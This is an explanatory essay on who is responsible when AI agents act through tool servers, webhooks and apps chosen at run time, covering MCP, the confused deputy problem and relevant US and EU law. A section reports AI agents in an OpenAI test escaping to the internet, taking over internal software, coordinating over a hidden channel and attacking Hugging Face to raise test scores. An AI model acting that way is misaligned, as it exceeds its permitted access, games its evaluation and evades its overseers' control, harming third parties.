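# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts through intermediaries chosen at run time

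## How an agent's request reaches a component it did not choose

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone. The model on its own produces text, so the agent has to use other software to send an email or change a calendar entry. Often neither the programmers who built the agent nor the person using it has chosen that software in advance. The agent names or describes an operation as it runs, and another program then finds a component that offers it. If the component does something harmful, the people involved can often truthfully say that they did not write it, did not choose it, or could not inspect it. They may still disagree about who is responsible.

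Run-time resolution means deciding which component will handle a request when the request arrives, rather than when programmers write the software. An intermediary is any component between the agent and the effect of its action, such as another app, a plugin or a program on a remote machine. The resolver, which may be an operating system, a catalogue or the language model itself, picks the intermediary or supplies the list of candidates.

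Software sent requests to components it did not choose long before AI agents existed, because the sender then does not need to know which components are available. *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a restaurant review app that can show a restaurant's location although its developer wrote no mapping software. The app sends a request for a map of an address, and the phone finds an app that draws maps. This works with whichever map app the phone's owner prefers, including one released after the review app. Naming a particular map app in the code would be safer in one respect, since the request would always go to that app, but the feature would fail on every phone without it.

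The price is that the sender gives up some knowledge of the recipient. How much it gives up depends on the channel.

### Four channels

On Android phones, one app asks another for something by sending a message called an intent. An explicit intent specifies which app should receive it, while an implicit intent specifies only an operation, such as viewing a location, and Android finds an app to handle it. Each app includes a file listing the operations and kinds of data it accepts, and Android checks the request against these lists. If several apps match, the user chooses from a menu and can set a default. If only one matches, Android opens it without showing a menu, according to OWASP's *MASTG-KNOW-0137*, an entry in a guide to testing mobile app security.

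The operating system chooses, sometimes with the user's help, from components that have declared they can handle the request. Nobody checks whether they are suitable. Chin and colleagues point out that a component can declare that it handles any operation, whether or not it suits the job. They found communication flaws in 12 of the 20 apps they analysed. The sending app can detect whether anything answered and may get a result back, but it has no guarantee that the recipient is the one its developer intended. The problem is worse with services, which run in the background, because the user sees nothing on the screen. In 2011 Android settled ties between competing services at random. Google has since closed part of this gap by blocking, from Android 5.0 onwards, one way of connecting to a service by implicit intent. It also warns programmers in its Android Developers documentation that they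 "can't be certain what service will respond".

A webhook is a web address that one service calls automatically to tell another that something has happened. Jeff Lindsay, writing as progrium, made an early case for the idea in *Web hooks to revolutionize the web* (2007), comparing it with the Unix command line, where a user can feed the output of one program into another. The owner of an online shop, for example, chooses an address once, and the shop's software posts a message there whenever an order comes in. The software has the address and usually gets back a short code confirming receipt. It has no information about the program behind the address, which the receiver can replace without telling anyone. Lindsay liked this openness because users at the receiving end "can do whatever they want".

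A registry is a catalogue that people or programs use to find and install plugins, skills or tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers an agent operations it can call, with descriptions written by the server's author. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol launched in November 2024 that lets agents find and call them. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes how MCP's official registry, still in preview, works. The registry stores entries that point to packages or servers elsewhere, but not the code itself. Marketplaces copy those entries and may add ratings or make their own selection, and the applications that run agents are meant to read from the marketplaces.

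The registry's maintainers decide what to list, a marketplace decides what to show, and a person or an application decides what to install. Whoever installs a server sees a name, a description and perhaps a rating, but cannot see the code if the server runs on someone else's machine. The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to the package stores and marketplaces, but they do remove bad entries after listing them. When the preview opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited users to report servers that contained malicious code or impersonated a legitimate service. Removing an entry does not by itself affect copies that people have already installed.

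When an agent uses tool servers, the language model usually chooses which tools to call. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's instructions. The model receives text: a tool's name, its description, the inputs it expects and, later, the server's reply. It has no access to the server's code, or to anything the server does apart from replying. MCP is already widely used. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the software kits for building on MCP were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, and that Claude's directory, which millions of people use every day, listed over 950 servers.

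A single request can pass through several of these channels. An agent may pick a tool on a server that somebody installed from a registry, and that server may then post to a webhook. Such combinations will probably become more common, since the November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes webhooks among the planned ways for a server to notify an agent that work has finished.

### One tool call in order

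Suppose a user tells an agent to email an invoice to a customer. The host is the application that runs the agent and connects it to tools. It contains clients, small connectors that each talk to exactly one server. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host handles permissions and keeps the full conversation, while a server should not be able to read that conversation or see into other servers.

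1. The client asks the server what it offers. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The list can change later, and the server sets how long the client may rely on a stored copy (five minutes in the specification's example).
2. The host gives the descriptions to the model, together with those from any other connected servers. The model reads them as text, alongside the user's request.
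3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs: the recipient, the subject line, the invoice.
4. The host may stop here and ask the user. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the inputs before sending them. Both are recommendations and not conditions of compliance.
5. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server. Since July 2026 each such message stands alone, and any machine running the server can answer it, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explained when they announced the change.
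6. The server acts. The protocol covers the messages on either side of this step and very little within it.
7. The server returns a result, perhaps the words "Email sent", and the client passes it to the model, which tells the user that the job is done.

The protocol gives the host no information about step 6 except what the server writes in step 7. The host can check that a result fits the format declared by the server's author, if there is one, but it cannot determine from the result whether the email went to one address or two.

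The confirmation in step 4 is of limited help for a related reason. It shows the user the inputs, which can be correct even if the server then misuses them. There also isn't always a user to ask. The maintainers are working on an extension for file transfers, which they described in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the draft, the host asks the user for approval before sending a file, but if no user is present, the agent's standing policy determines whether the file is sent.

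### Name, identity and behaviour

People easily confuse a component's name, who takes responsibility for it, and what it does. Most safeguards in use address only one of these.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a name is a fairly weak way to identify a component. Tool names need to be unique only within a single server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The MCP specification also advises against telling servers apart by the names they report, because two servers may report the same one. Shared names make spoofing possible, which means passing off one component as another by its name, description or address.

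The MCP Registry addresses identity, meaning who publishes or runs a component. A publisher has to prove control of a web domain or of an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the server's registered name then begins with that domain or account. A user can therefore be fairly confident that a server registered under example.com comes from whoever controls example.com, but the check doesn't establish whether that person is honest or careful.

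Behaviour is what the component does when an agent calls it. A server's author can label a tool, for instance as one that only reads data or one whose changes may be destructive. In a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers describe all these labels as hints that are not guaranteed to match what the tool does. Clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is somewhat circular, because a host can rely on a label only once it trusts the supplier (whoever writes or operates the intermediary), and a host that trusts the supplier has less need of the label.

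Knowing one of these facts does not establish the others. A server from a verified publisher can start copying mail after an update, even though its name and publisher stay the same. A programmer can also learn fairly well how an anonymous author's code behaves by reading and running it. When people argue about whether somebody "knew" which component would act, it helps to ask which of the three facts they mean.

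### The confused deputy

Harm can also occur when every component in a chain does what its makers intended. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

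Hardy asks who is to blame. The answer is not obvious, because the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company later extended the compiler's permissions. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which it was using for each act. Security engineers now use "confused deputy" to mean a program led to use its own authority for someone else's purpose.

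Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wanted the compiler to write notes to a file would give it a token for that file, and a user without a token for the billing records could not have directed any output there. The Model Context Protocol specification mostly keeps identification and permission separate. When a server that authenticates its callers issues an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, the specification advises treating it as a name and checking the caller's permission on every call.

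An agent can be misled much as the compiler was. It acts with permissions that its user granted, and it reads text from several sources, including tool descriptions and results that suppliers wrote. If some of that text steers the agent, it may use the user's authority for someone else's purposes. The parallel is loose, since the compiler followed fixed rules and a model may or may not follow what it reads. It also doesn't cover a tool server whose author built it to copy mail in secret. Hardy treats that as a companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a user hands over authority by running a program and the program abuses it. The difference matters for blame because somebody intended what a Trojan horse does, whereas a confused deputy can do damage even if nobody who built it meant any harm.

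### The invoices

A small, fictional plumbing firm uses an agent for its paperwork. The bookkeeper tells the agent to email the month's invoices. The agent has no email tool, so the host searches a marketplace and offers a server with a plausible name and description. The bookkeeper accepts it and connects the firm's mail account. Every customer receives the right invoice and the agent reports success, but the server also sends a copy of each invoice to an address that nobody at the firm recognises. Some weeks later, a customer discovers that a stranger has their name, address and a list of the work done in their house. Real tool servers have misbehaved in comparable ways.

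These are the parties:

- The user is the bookkeeper, who gave the instruction and accepted the tool.
- The deployer is the firm, which put the agent to work and benefits from its actions.
- The model developer trained the language model that picked the tool and filled in its inputs.
- The host's maker decided when the application would ask for approval and what it would show.
- The registry is the marketplace where the host found the server, along with the official catalogue behind it.
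- The protocol designer wrote the rules by which hosts and servers exchange messages.
- The supplier wrote the email server and runs it.
- The injured customer dealt only with the firm and had no chance to refuse the tool.

The story leaves open why the server copies the mail. The supplier may have planned it, an intruder may have taken over the supplier's account, or a programmer may have forgotten to remove an address used for testing. Some answers to the question of who is responsible look much stronger in one of these versions than in another.

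The word "responsible" also has causal, moral and legal senses. Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference to the outcome. The leak required the supplier's code, the marketplace's listing and the bookkeeper's click, so nearly everyone involved is causally responsible. Moral responsibility concerns blame, which usually depends on what a party knew or should have known and what else it could have done. The bookkeeper helped cause the leak but may not deserve blame. Legal responsibility concerns who must compensate the customer or face a penalty. The law sometimes places it on a party that did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake, and contracts can then shift the cost among the businesses involved.

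There are four main views on who should be held responsible for the leak. The first holds the deployer responsible, because the firm chose to delegate the work and benefits from it. The second holds the supplier responsible, because its code did the copying and it was best placed to know about it. The third holds those who design or run the routing responsible (here the host's maker, the registry and the protocol designer), because their decisions determined what the firm could see and what protection it had against a bad server. The fourth divides responsibility among the parties according to what each of them did, which depends on records good enough to show it.

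## The view that whoever deploys the agent is responsible

The plumbing firm's customers had no say in whether it sent its invoices by hand, through an agent or through a server from a marketplace. People who hold the deployer responsible think this largely settles the question. In their view, the firm chose how to do its paperwork, so it answers to its customers when the paperwork goes wrong, whatever software it used.

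Several facts about the deployer support this view. The firm chose to have an agent send its invoices when it could have kept sending them itself. It gains from lower costs or faster payment, so it seems unfair for its customers to bear the losses. It has some control over what the agent can do, since it decides which accounts to connect. Customers can also find the firm easily because they have its address and a contract with it, whereas the supplier may be in another country and identifiable only by a username.

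Another argument for this view is that a firm should not escape liability by replacing an employee with an agent. If a clerk at the firm had carelessly sent copies of the invoices to a stranger, the firm would normally have to compensate the customers, because employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. If using an agent instead removed that duty, customers would lose protection through a decision they had no part in. Firms would also have a reason to automate even where agents did the job worse. Run-time resolution would strengthen this incentive, because the less a firm knew about the components its agent might use, the better its excuse would be.

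The deployer stands out because all of these considerations usually apply to it, though each can also apply to other parties. Suppliers and marketplaces may profit too, and the host's maker decides which permissions the firm can adjust.

### Contracts made by software

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for US states to adopt, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which addresses part of this question. Nearly every state has since enacted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract.

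Section 14 makes the contract possible, and section 9 determines whose contract it is by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. In their official comments, the drafters explain that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which they regard as a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs appeared.

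The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that countries can enact. If the parties to a contract have agreed how to attribute automated actions, their agreement governs. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Broadly, though, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. If a builder's agent ordered ten thousand taps, the order would normally bind the builder, but perhaps not if the seller could see that the builder wanted ten.

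These rules determine whom a contract binds. No agent made a contract with the plumbing firm's customers, who are complaining about a leak, so the rules help them only by analogy. But if an agent accepts a supplier's terms of service on its own, the firm has probably accepted them too, including any clause that caps what the supplier must pay for harm its server causes. Attributing the agent's acts to the deployer can therefore weaken the deployer's claim against the supplier.

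### Tools, employees and contractors

Lawyers use the word "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, leaves software out of this definition, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument.

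Treating an AI agent as a tool seems to favour holding the deployer responsible, but it also removes one of the strongest grounds for doing so. The rule that makes blameless employers pay for their employees' mistakes applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and a tool can't commit one. People whose tools injure somebody usually have to pay only if they were careless, though special rules cover some cases, such as unusually dangerous activities. The substitution argument is therefore better read as a case for extending the employer rule to AI agents than as a description of what courts already do.

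The bookkeeper, however, is an employee. If the bookkeeper was careless in accepting the email server, the firm is responsible, as employers ordinarily are for their employees' carelessness.

The supplier of the email server looks more like an independent contractor, such as a courier company. Under the common law, a client isn't usually liable for a contractor's wrongs. Exceptions include cases where the client chose the contractor carelessly and certain duties that a business cannot delegate. The first could matter a good deal with run-time resolution, because a firm may have let a program choose the contractor with no check on the candidates.

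### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

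The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

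This approach appeals to injured outsiders because it can leave them with little to prove. Moffatt's claim succeeded even though the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the tribunal did not inquire into who had built it or why it went wrong.

However, the decision has limited reach, and it doesn't bind other courts. The customer was harmed by relying on words on the airline's own website, and no outside component had acted without the airline's knowledge. Rivers also found that Air Canada had been careless, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

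### What AB 316 removes and what it leaves

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, bars a deployer from arguing that its software acted on its own and so no human being caused the harm. A deployer could otherwise argue this even while accepting that the software is not a legal person. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central wording, which covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff and prevents that defendant from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

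AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to sue. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of an existing claim, including carelessness or knowledge where the claim requires it. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and offer evidence of comparative fault, meaning other people's share of the blame.

Suppose the plumbing firm is in California and its agent picked the email server with nobody watching. Under AB 316, the firm probably could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the choice. It could still argue that the supplier did the copying and should bear most or all of the blame, and this argument is likely to be the important one in disputes about intermediaries.

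How much the firm would have to pay depends on the kind of loss. In California, when several wrongdoers contribute to one injury, each is generally liable for all of the victim's economic loss but only for its own share of losses such as distress. If the firm was at fault to any degree, a customer who lost money could therefore collect the full amount from it and leave it to pursue the supplier. A customer who suffered only worry might recover very little from the firm.

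### The Hugging Face intrusion

A far larger dispute over an AI company's responsibility for its agents began with a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

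OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities without the classifiers meant to block high-risk activity. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate complaint in which the plaintiff alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents allegedly sought data that would improve their test scores.

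There had been warnings. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a piece of internal software and took control of it a month later. OpenAI took the software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 10 July, the agents were using leaked credentials against Hugging Face.

In this incident, no component posed as another, and no resolver sent the agents' requests to the wrong place. The case is therefore relevant only to who is responsible for what agents do autonomously, not to how responsibility should be divided between a deployer and a bad supplier. OpenAI both developed the models and deployed the agents, so the case doesn't separate those two roles either.

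The Hugging Face intrusion casts some doubt on the idea that victims can easily find the deployer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Unlike a customer who receives a bad invoice and knows which business sent it, a company attacked over the internet by an unknown agent may not know who deployed it unless the deployer comes forward.

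Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and relies on AB 316 to preempt the defence that the agents did it. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, but no damages. Because Hugging Face is not a party, LASST has to show its own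 injury, and it cites dozens of hours of staff time it diverted to the incident.

In this suit, AB 316 rules out one defence but does not establish what anybody at OpenAI knew, and the computer crime law covers those who "knowingly" gain access without permission. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The claim about the agents is more novel. There is some evidence for it, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that some agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. It is less clear that a court would treat a tool's reasoning as its owner's knowledge. The claim about employees is more conventional, but it requires proof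 of what particular people knew or avoided finding out.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about the safety of its testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and disgorgement of any gains from the alleged misconduct, meaning OpenAI would have to hand them over. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

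Bonta's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they argue, OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, though it knew they were dangerous. They don't argue that OpenAI would be responsible however careful it had been, so the case is one of ordinary fault on a very large scale. A win for the state would show that careless deployers can't escape responsibility by blaming an autonomous agent, but it may not show much about whether careful deployers are responsible.

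OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". In response to the state's suit, it argues that it is being singled out over a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other labs are also being sued. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated to November, four nonprofits make related claims against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. All three cases are at an early stage, and none appears to have produced a ruling on who is liable. Neither LASST nor the state is seeking compensation for Hugging Face, so even a clear victory for them would not settle who has to pay the victim of an agent's acts.

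### How the plumbing firm fares

The invoice story has three versions, depending on whether the supplier, an intruder or a programmer's oversight caused the copying. If deployers are liable regardless of fault, the firm owes its customers the same amount in each version. The cause matters only when the firm later tries to recover its money from the supplier or the intruder. This rule helps the customers, who cannot find out which version is true.

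If liability depends on fault, the firm is liable only if it did something wrong. The bookkeeper connected the firm's mail account to a server that nobody had checked. A court might find that careless in a hospital or a bank, but the answer is much less clear for a plumbing firm with no technical staff, particularly if the host presented the server as a normal choice.

The firm's control over permissions is also weaker than it first appeared. If the firm had connected only a separate mailbox for invoices, the server could not have read or leaked old correspondence. But any server that emails invoices has to receive them, and it can then copy them. To prevent the leak that occurred, the firm would have needed a different supplier or no agent at all.

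It is hard to blame the firm much on these facts. Those who would still make it pay have to argue that it chose the arrangement and profited from it, or that customers need someone they can seek compensation from.

### Components that the deployer could not inspect

The obvious objection is that holding someone responsible for what they had no way of discovering is unjust, because it looks like punishing bad luck. The firm could not see the server's code and could not have understood it anyway.

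The objection is a reason not to blame the deployer, and perhaps not to penalize it. It is a weaker reason not to make the deployer pay compensation, because the law often requires compensation without fault, as it does from employers. Makers of defective products can also be liable without proof of carelessness, though that rule is more relevant to suppliers. The usual justification is that someone innocent will bear the loss whatever happens, and that it is better for this to be the business whose activity created the risk than a stranger to it. The business can spread the cost over its prices or insure against it. It can also decide that the activity isn't worth the risk, which a customer who doesn't know about the agent cannot do.

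The deployer's ignorance is also partly a result of its own decisions. The firm could not inspect the server, but it could have restricted its agent to suppliers it had some reason to trust. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, is written for organisations that adopt agents and covers accountability and third-party components. Such guidance doesn't create liability by itself, but a court deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care could treat it as evidence of what careful organisations do.

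A deployer who is liable to the customer also need not bear the cost in the end. The supplier can agree to indemnify the firm, that is, to cover losses the server causes it. The customer then has one simple claim against a known business, and the businesses settle the rest between them. In principle, a contract can move the cost to whoever could have prevented the leak most cheaply, whether that is the supplier or someone else.

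This reply works well for a bank that buys software from a large vendor after months of negotiation, but less well when an agent chooses the supplier at run time. An indemnity requires a contract, and the firm's only contract with the supplier may be standard terms that the bookkeeper, or the agent, accepted in a second. Suppose the leak costs the firm $20,000 and those terms limit the supplier's liability to one year's fees, which are $100. The firm then bears $19,900 of the loss even if the supplier was entirely to blame. Even a generous indemnity would not help if the supplier is anonymous or has no money.

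A deployer can respond by allowing its agent to use only suppliers that have signed acceptable terms, though it then loses some of the flexibility it wanted from run-time resolution. It can also seek an indemnity from a larger company in the chain, such as the host's maker or the marketplace, or buy insurance. Whether strict liability would be fair to a small firm depends heavily on which of these protections it can get and at what price.

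The view is harder to apply to private individuals. Air Canada chose its chatbot, profited from it, controlled it and was easy to find. Someone who asks an agent on their phone to book a restaurant also counts as a deployer, because they chose to use it and benefit from the booking. But the company that runs the agent may control most of its permissions, and it can absorb a loss more easily than the user, who can't negotiate an indemnity or pass the cost on to customers. Some of the reasons for holding deployers responsible then apply to the user and others to the company, so a rule that the deployer is responsible doesn't determine which of them should pay.

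## The view that whoever supplies the intermediary is responsible

It is hard to blame the plumbing firm much, mainly because somebody else's code copied the invoices. People who hold the supplier responsible think whoever made or runs that code should answer for what it does, much as a boiler manufacturer answers for a boiler that explodes in a customer's house.

Supporters of this view argue mainly that only the supplier can see what a server on its own machine does with a message. The supplier also controls the updates, so even if a firm could inspect one version of the server, it would learn little about the next.

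Suppliers also make the claims that everyone else relies on, including the descriptions that language models use to pick tools. A supplier that says its tool emails a given recipient is inviting agents to hand over emails, so it is reasonable to hold the supplier to that description. The argument is stronger when the intermediary is chosen at run time, because an agent that finds a server seconds before using it may have little other information about it.

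These reasons are much weaker when the component works as described and the agent uses it badly. If an agent calls a file-deleting tool on the wrong folder, the supplier knows what the tool does but not which folder the user needs. The supplier might be at fault for leaving out a warning or a way to undo the deletion, but the deployer or the model developer is usually a better candidate for blame.

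### Deceit, carelessness and takeover

A supplier that builds an email server to copy people's mail is clearly responsible for the leak. It intended the harm, and the bookkeeper's haste in accepting the server doesn't excuse the supplier. The difficulty with deceitful suppliers is finding them and making them pay damages.

A careless supplier, such as one whose programmer left a test address in the code, meant no harm but could have found the mistake by checking its work. Under ordinary negligence rules, the customers would have to prove that the supplier owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it. This is hard when they have no contract with the supplier and cannot see the code.

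If an intruder took over the supplier's account, the intruder is the main wrongdoer and the supplier is partly a victim. How much blame the supplier deserves depends on how quickly it warned users and on its precautions, such as whether publishing a new version required more than a password.

A deceitful supplier has an incentive to claim that it made a mistake or was hacked, and the firm and its customers will rarely be able to disprove this. This is an argument for making suppliers pay damages without proof of fault, as the European Union does for defective products.

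### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products even if the manufacturers were careful. The 1985 directive it replaced left unclear what counted as a product. The new directive covers software, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. A tool server that a company supplies commercially therefore appears to count as a product, even if the company charges nothing for it.

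The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament confirms in its summary, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. But if a supplier substantially modifies its software through an update, the updated version counts as newly available from that moment, so the new rules will probably cover many existing tool servers over time.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Since the manufacturer usually holds the evidence, a court must order it to disclose what is relevant once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult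 and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. The rules would help anyone harmed by a server that only its supplier can inspect.

Under the European Union's directive, a component can be a piece of software or a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the component's manufacturer or the product's manufacturer, provided that the component was within the latter's control. A component is within that manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrated it, or authorised or consented to somebody else doing so. In the preamble's example, a smart television is presented as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website,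 and the television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app alongside the app's developer. But a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them.

By the same reasoning, a host's maker that advertises a built-in email tool run by another company probably shares liability for it. If the maker only lets users connect servers they choose themselves, the supplier alone is probably liable. The plumbing firm's host falls between these cases because it searched a marketplace and offered the bookkeeper a particular server.

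Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A supplier therefore can't defend itself by proving that its server was harmless when the firm connected it.

Liability after a takeover is less clear. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because an outsider contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a vulnerability that made the product defective. If the intruder got in through a flaw in the server, the supplier would probably be liable. But a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it did not place on the market, and the preamble mentions products that left the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A supplier could argue that a malicious version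 published with a stolen password is such a product.

The directive offers almost nothing for the leaked invoices. It covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the victim doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Leaks and other breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Only natural persons can claim, so the firm could not recover its own losses. If a defective tool server wiped somebody's family photographs and recovering them cost €400, the owner could claim that sum from the supplier, but a customer whose name and address went to a stranger would have to use another law.

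The applicable law would probably be the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which has its own right to compensation. Under it, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf is liable for damage it causes by acting outside the other's instructions, as a supplier that secretly copied invoices would have done.

### Suppliers to high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI system, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that rank job applicants, may be unable to fulfil some of their duties without help from the companies whose components they use. The European Commission's current text of *Article 25* therefore requires the provider and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system to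 make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

Sending invoices is not a high-risk use, so this duty would not cover the plumbing firm's email server. It would apply if a company sold an agent for ranking job applicants and the agent called an outside server to read their CVs. But the duty would be hard to meet if the agent chose that server at run time, because the company cannot negotiate with a supplier its agent has not yet found. The company would have to restrict the agent to suppliers that had already signed an agreement, or rely on standard terms accepted by software, which might not be detailed enough. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles fixed in the Act.

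A deployer can also become a provider. If the plumbing firm adapted a general-purpose agent to choose whom to hire, it would take on the provider's duties for that system. The original provider would then have to give the firm documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It also added fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to make written agreements. Article 25 gives injured people no right to compensation, but the agreements could serve as evidence of what a supplier knew and promised.

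### Reporting duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They must report any vulnerability in their products that somebody is actively exploiting, and any severe incident, including those that could put malicious code into users' systems.

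According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

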